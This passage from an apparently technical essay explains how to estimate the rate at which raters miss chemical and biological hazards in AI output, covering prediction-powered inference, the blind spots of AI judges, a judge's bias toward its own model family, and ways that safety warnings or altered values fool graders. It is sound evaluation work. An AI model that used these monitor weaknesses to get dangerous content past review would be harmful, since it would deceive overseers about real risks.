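Both methods also assume that, among items with the same true status, one person's mistake doesn't make another person more or less likely to make it. This lets the computer multiply their chances of error. The assumption fails when generalists lack the same knowledge.

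The consequences can be severe. Suppose 100 of 10,000 items are hazardous, and people without training cannot recognize 30 of those. Two generalists each catch 60 of the other 70, and their misses are independent. An expert catches 90% of each kind, which is 63 of the 70 and 27 of the 30. Nobody flags a safe item.

| | Truth | Model's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards | 100 | 70 |
| Each generalist's miss rate | 40% | 14% |
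| Expert's miss rate | 10% | 10% |
| Expert's false alarms | 0 | 27 |

The model counts the expert's 27 best catches as mistakes because neither generalist agrees with them, so it estimates that the generalists miss 14% of hazards when they actually miss 40%. The developer could not detect this error from the data, because the wrong estimate fits the labels perfectly. Adding more generalists with the same knowledge gap would make the developer more confident in the wrong estimate.

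A second expert would help. If the two experts' mistakes are independent, both will flag about 24 of the 30 opaque hazards, far more items than both would falsely flag by chance. Statisticians can also add terms to the model for mistakes that some labellers share, but these terms add unknowns, so they require more labellers or further assumptions.

Planted items can also anchor the model, because the developer can label the hazardous ones in advance. If the planted set includes opaque hazards, the ratings provide direct evidence that generalists tend to miss the same ones. The developer still has to assume that generalists do about as badly on kinds of hazard that the planted set leaves out.

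## Using AI models to make expert time go further

At five minutes an item, a specialist would need more than 4,000 hours to read 50,000 items, while an AI model can label them all within hours. But if a developer replaces the experts' labels with the model's, they learn only how often generalists disagree with the model. Two narrower uses are sound because experts still supply the reference labels.

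Researchers can use a model to make expert time go further in two ways. They can use the model's scores to set each item's chance of being sent to an expert, as in the stratified audit described earlier. They can also have the model label every item and have experts label a random sample, which shows how far off the model's count is.

### Correcting the model's count

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, gave the second method its name. For a simple rate, it is the same as the "difference estimator" from survey statistics. If a hazardous item counts as 1 and a safe one as 0,

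corrected rate = model's hazard rate on all items + average of (expert label − model label) in the sample.

Suppose generalists have passed 50,000 items, and the model flags 600 of them (1.2%) as hazardous. Experts then label a random 1,000 of the 50,000. The model flags 15 of these and the experts flag 9, so the average difference between expert and model labels is (9 − 15) ÷ 1,000, or −0.6 percentage points. The corrected rate is 1.2% − 0.6% = 0.6%, or 300 missed hazards among the 50,000 items.

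The expert sample alone would give 0.9%, or 450 misses. The correction changes this estimate because the sample probably contained more hazards than average. The model flags 1.2% of all items, which would be about 12 in a random 1,000, but it flagged 15 in the sample.

| Method | Estimated misses | Miss rate if generalists caught 600 others |
|---|---|---|
| Model's labels, uncorrected | 600 | 50% |
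| Expert sample alone | 450 | 43% |
| Model corrected by the sample | 300 | 33% |

The corrected estimate is right on average even if the model flags too much or too little, because the experts' labels on the sample measure that error. This holds only if the sample is random and the model hasn't learned from the experts' labels on it. If a developer adjusts the prompt until the model matches the experts on those 1,000 items, the model will look more accurate than it is on the other 49,000. The prompt and threshold should therefore be final before the experts start labeling.

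### When the correction narrows the interval

With *n* items in the sample and *N* in total, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(*D* ÷ *n* + *M* ÷ *N*),

where *D* is the variance of the differences between model and expert labels, and *M* is the variance of the model's labels. Because *N* is so large, nearly all the uncertainty comes from *D*. The totals of 15 and 9 don't determine *D*, which depends on how many items the model and the experts both flagged.

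The table shows the estimated misses with their margins of error. The expert sample alone gives 450 ± 295.

| Of the experts' 9 hazards, the model flagged | Plain correction | Tuned correction |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 300 ± 245 | 360 ± 190 |
| 8 | 300 ± 280 | 370 ± 215 |
| 7 | 300 ± 315 | 380 ± 235 |
| 5 | 300 ± 370 | 400 ± 265 |

The plain correction beats the expert sample only if the model caught at least 8 of the 9 hazards the experts found. This is because, when hazards are rare, the correction helps only if the model's misses and false alarms in the sample total fewer than the hazards the experts found. If the model caught 8, it made 1 miss and 7 false alarms, for a total of 8 mistakes, which is fewer than 9. If it caught 7, it made 2 misses and 8 false alarms, for a total of 10.

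This standard is demanding. A model that caught every hazard but flagged 1% of safe items would make about 10 mistakes per 1,000 items, too many to meet it. But if a fifth of all items were hazardous, a model could be wrong on nearly 16% of items and still help.

The tuned version in the right-hand column comes from *PPI++* (2023). It gives the model a weight, λ:

tuned rate = experts' rate in the sample + λ × (model's rate on all items − model's rate in the sample).

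Setting λ to 1 gives the plain correction, and setting it to 0 leaves the model out. For yes-or-no labels, the best λ is roughly the share of the model's flagged items that experts also flag, minus the share of its unflagged items that experts flag. If all 9 hazards are among the model's 15 flags, λ is 9 ÷ 15 = 0.6, and the tuned rate is 0.9% − 0.6 × 0.3% = 0.72%, or 360 misses. This estimate is about as precise as one from 2,400 expert labels without a model, which saves nearly 120 hours of expert time at five minutes per label.

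Chen, Lu and colleagues proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) that, in large samples, no method gets more precision out of such yes-or-no labels than the tuned version with the best λ. They also found that the older formula from the previous section, which uses a labeller's catch rate and false alarm rate, is always less precise in large samples than the plain correction. Using it here would also mean estimating the model's catch rate from only nine hazards.

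*PPI++* claimed that its intervals "always improve" on those from expert labels alone. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) showed that this holds only when there are many expert labels. The developer has to estimate λ, the weight given to the model's labels, from the same small sample. If the model's labels are nearly uninformative, errors in λ make the result worse than ignoring the model. The usual calculation treats λ as known, so it reports a narrower interval whether or not the estimate has improved. In a test on protein data with 20 expert labels, the 95% intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time.

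Mani and colleagues' remedy is to estimate λ on one half of the expert sample, apply it to the other half, then swap the halves and average the results. With nine hazards, each half would contain only four or five, which is very few for estimating λ. The small number of hazards also makes all the margins in the table rough. For 9 in 1,000, the exact interval is about 205 to 850 misses, rather than 155 to 745. A developer in this position would do better to find more hazards, for instance by stratifying, than to refine the formula.

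### How closely AI labels match experts'

How much a model helps therefore depends on how well it matches specialists on technical text. Two validation studies from 2026 give very different impressions.

In *FUSE*, three chemical and biological safety experts scored each item out of 100 without seeing the AI judge's score or knowing which model had produced the text. They agreed closely, with an intraclass correlation of 0.91 for the defence records and 0.85 for the harmful responses. The AI judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, ranked the items in roughly the same order as the experts, with rank correlations of 0.78 and 0.63, but its scores were on average 23.8 and 18.4 points higher than theirs. Its intraclass correlation with the experts, which reflects agreement on the scores themselves and not just their order, was only 0.51 on both tasks.

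The judge's scores were too high for both the defence records and the responses, so they overstated how well models resisted misuse and how dangerous the responses were.

Subtracting the average excess of 23.8 points would not fix this. On defence records that the experts considered safe, the judge's score was typically 3.5 points too high, but on those they considered unsafe it was 46 points too high. If a developer treated any score below 50 as hazardous, a record that the experts scored at 30 might get 76 from the judge and still pass with about 52 after the subtraction. On the harmful responses the pattern was reversed. The judge's scores were about 32 points too high on the ones experts considered safe and about 2 points too high on the unsafe ones, so it would mostly raise false alarms.

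A judge like this can still help choose which items experts read, since that requires only a ranking. Estimating a miss rate also requires a threshold between hazardous and safe, and the judge's threshold was wrong. With only 50 items per task, the figures are imprecise, and a stronger model than GPT-4o-mini might do better.

Li and colleagues found much closer agreement when they validated the severity labels on *SciHazard*'s questions. The AI committee gave the same label as the experts on about 91% of questions, and its weighted kappa with them was 0.96. This version of kappa weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so on a five-level scale, a one-level difference counts a sixteenth as much as a four-level one. Kappa was so high because every mismatch was by a single level.

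Rating a question's severity is probably easier than rating an answer's harm. To rate a question, the labeller only has to use the grid of legal controls and apparent purpose described earlier. Li and colleagues call this applying rules rather than exercising judgement. To rate an answer, the labeller has to work out whether the steps are correct, whether anything essential is missing and how hard the information would be to find elsewhere.

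The results for answers fit this explanation. Even the experts agreed only moderately on a single harm score. When Li and colleagues asked the AI model Gemini 3.1 Pro for such a score, its weighted kappa with a composite of the experts' narrower ratings was 0.15. With a checklist and web searches, it reached 0.77. Some of that agreement may come from the scoring formula, which appears to multiply the experts' and the model's ratings by the same question severity.

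In a further test, Li and colleagues changed critical values in responses to 200 harmful questions so that the procedures would no longer work. Scores from a model that judged the answers directly barely changed, while those from the checklist method fell by 27%. Adding safety warnings without removing any harmful content lowered scores from an older method, StrongReject, by 54%. Generalist raters probably also miss wrong values and underrate harmful content that comes with safety warnings.

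### A model with the raters' blind spots

If a model misses the same hazards as the generalists, using its labels as the reference will make the generalists look much more accurate than they are. Suppose generalists catch 600 hazards and miss 300, most of which are written in neutral technical language. A model trained on the generalists' labels may have learned to rely on the same alarming words they do. If it catches 570 of the hazards they caught and 30 of the hazards they missed, the generalists will appear to miss 5% of hazards (30 of 600), when they actually miss 33% (300 of 900).

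Calibrating the model on a few expert labels doesn't solve the problem. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) studied AI judges of computer code. Human experts scored 15 of 54 code directories, and a model calibrated on their scores labelled the other 39. According to the paper, its agreement figures mostly measure agreement with that model. The agents and judges all belonged to one model family, so the study could not separate that family's weaknesses from those of AI judges in general.

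Adding more AI judges may not help either, for the same reason that adding more generalists doesn't. On defence records in *FUSE*, four of five other AI judges agreed with GPT-4o-mini slightly more closely (0.79 to 0.85) than the experts did (0.78). The samples differed, so the gap may mean little, but a developer could not have learned from the judges' agreement alone that GPT-4o-mini was far too lenient on unsafe records.

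AI judges also have biases that human raters may not share. *Metric Match* (2026), a paper on choosing which items people label when checking an AI judge, lists preferences for longer answers, answers in a certain position and the model's own output. When rating harm in *FUSE*, GPT-4o-mini scored responses from its own GPT family 7.9 points above the other judges' average, compared with 1.4 to 2.6 points for responses from other families. This made related models look more dangerous, but in another task the bias could hide hazards. Using a judge from a different developer than the model that wrote the text is a sensible precaution.

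The best answer to the circularity objection is to have experts read a random sample of what the model passed. In the example, the model also missed 270 of the 300 hazards that generalists missed. If those 270 are among 50,000 passed items, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about five of them. Each one that an expert flags counts as +1 in the correction, and on average the estimate returns to 300. The model's misses make the estimate less precise, with an interval about as wide as it would be without a model, but they don't bias it.

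A sample of 100 expert labels would be too small. It would have a 58% chance of including none of the 270 hazards the model missed, and the developer might take that as proof that the model was reliable. Checking only the items the model flagged would be worse, because none of the 270 would be among them.

### When the model knows more than the experts

Expert review of a random sample works only if the experts can recognise the hazards in it. AI models now outperform specialists on some tests of biological knowledge.

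SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that the OpenAI model, released to a limited group on 26 June 2026, scored higher than every human expert on all four of SecureBio's knowledge tests. SecureBio reported similar results for GPT-5.5 after testing it in April. The comparison is not exact because experts often answered only some of the questions. One expert beat GPT-5.5 on a test of rare knowledge but had answered only two questions.

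A model can outscore every expert and still be a poor reference. Without OpenAI's Codex software, GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 54% on a test of practical virology and 68% on the test of rare knowledge, so it got many of the hardest questions wrong. The biologists who examined it by hand also found that it needed human input because its judgement and perspective were limited.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared how well 57 people with little biology experience solved difficult problems with AI models or with only the internet. Novices with AI outscored experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. On the virology test, novices with AI scored 28%, experts 22% and novices without AI 5%. The comparison with experts favours the novices, because the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices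 had ample time.

Zhang and colleagues had experts answer questions rather than grade models' answers, so their experiment didn't directly test their conclusion that even human experts can no longer reliably evaluate AI models. Spotting an error is often easier than producing the right answer, but a specialist who would have answered a question wrongly may still dismiss a correct and dangerous answer as unworkable. If the generalist also passed that answer, nobody counts the miss, and the measured miss rate is too low.

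### Other sources of a reference label

Experts could use AI models to find critical steps or relevant publications, which they may be able to check even if they would not have found them alone. But they may also adopt the model's assessment, which would bring back the circularity.

Zhang and colleagues found that people don't always use AI help well. On a test of molecular biology, novices with AI scored 25%, while AI models on their own scored 49%. Across the tests, when novices with AI said they were 100% confident, they were right only about 45% of the time. Experts would probably use a model better, but the study didn't test experts with AI.

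To make experts less likely to defer to the model, each expert can label the item alone, then read the model's arguments for and against calling it hazardous, and record any change to the label with the evidence for it. Keeping both labels shows how much the assistance changes experts' judgments. The developer can also include a few arguments that other specialists know to be false. If experts often accept them, the assisted labels are not a trustworthy reference.

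Harmless laboratory procedures can test how well experts judge whether instructions work, without anyone carrying out a dangerous answer. Specialists choose safe, routine procedures that require skills similar to those needed for hazardous ones, and a model writes instructions for each procedure. Experts predict which instructions will succeed, and laboratory staff then try them under normal safety rules. If 100 sets of instructions work and experts had predicted that 20 of them would fail, the experts may be underrating dangerous answers in the same way.

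Such experiments are slow and expensive, and success with a harmless procedure may not carry over to a hazardous one. They also measure whether instructions work, but not how serious the consequences would be. Zhang and colleagues call the step from digital tasks to the laboratory an urgent open question. Computational tasks are easier to check. In SecureBio's tests, for example, models write code for a laboratory robot and can run it in a simulator.

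Unpublished research can serve as an outside check too. When SecureBio's experts asked GPT-5.5 to propose experiments for a given set of samples, its plan largely matched a completed but unpublished study. This comparison relies less on the expert's opinion, though few developers will have access to suitable studies.

The last option is to compare methods that are likely to miss hazards for different reasons, such as unaided experts, a checklist written by another specialist and an AI model from a different developer. The overlap between their findings gives a rough estimate of how many hazards they all miss, just as ecologists estimate animal populations by marking animals and counting how many they recapture. If experts find 80 hazards, a second method finds 80 and 64 are common to both, the estimated total is 80 × 80 ÷ 64 = 100. Together the two methods found 96, so both missed about 4.

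This calculation assumes that the methods' errors are independent, as the simpler latent class models do. If both methods found the same 80 of 100 hazards, the estimated total would be 80, which leaves out the 20 that both missed. Laboratory results are more likely to be independent of expert opinion than the judgments of a second AI model that learned from the same literature.

Some answers will remain beyond every available check. The developer should treat these like the undecided items in an audit, not as safe.
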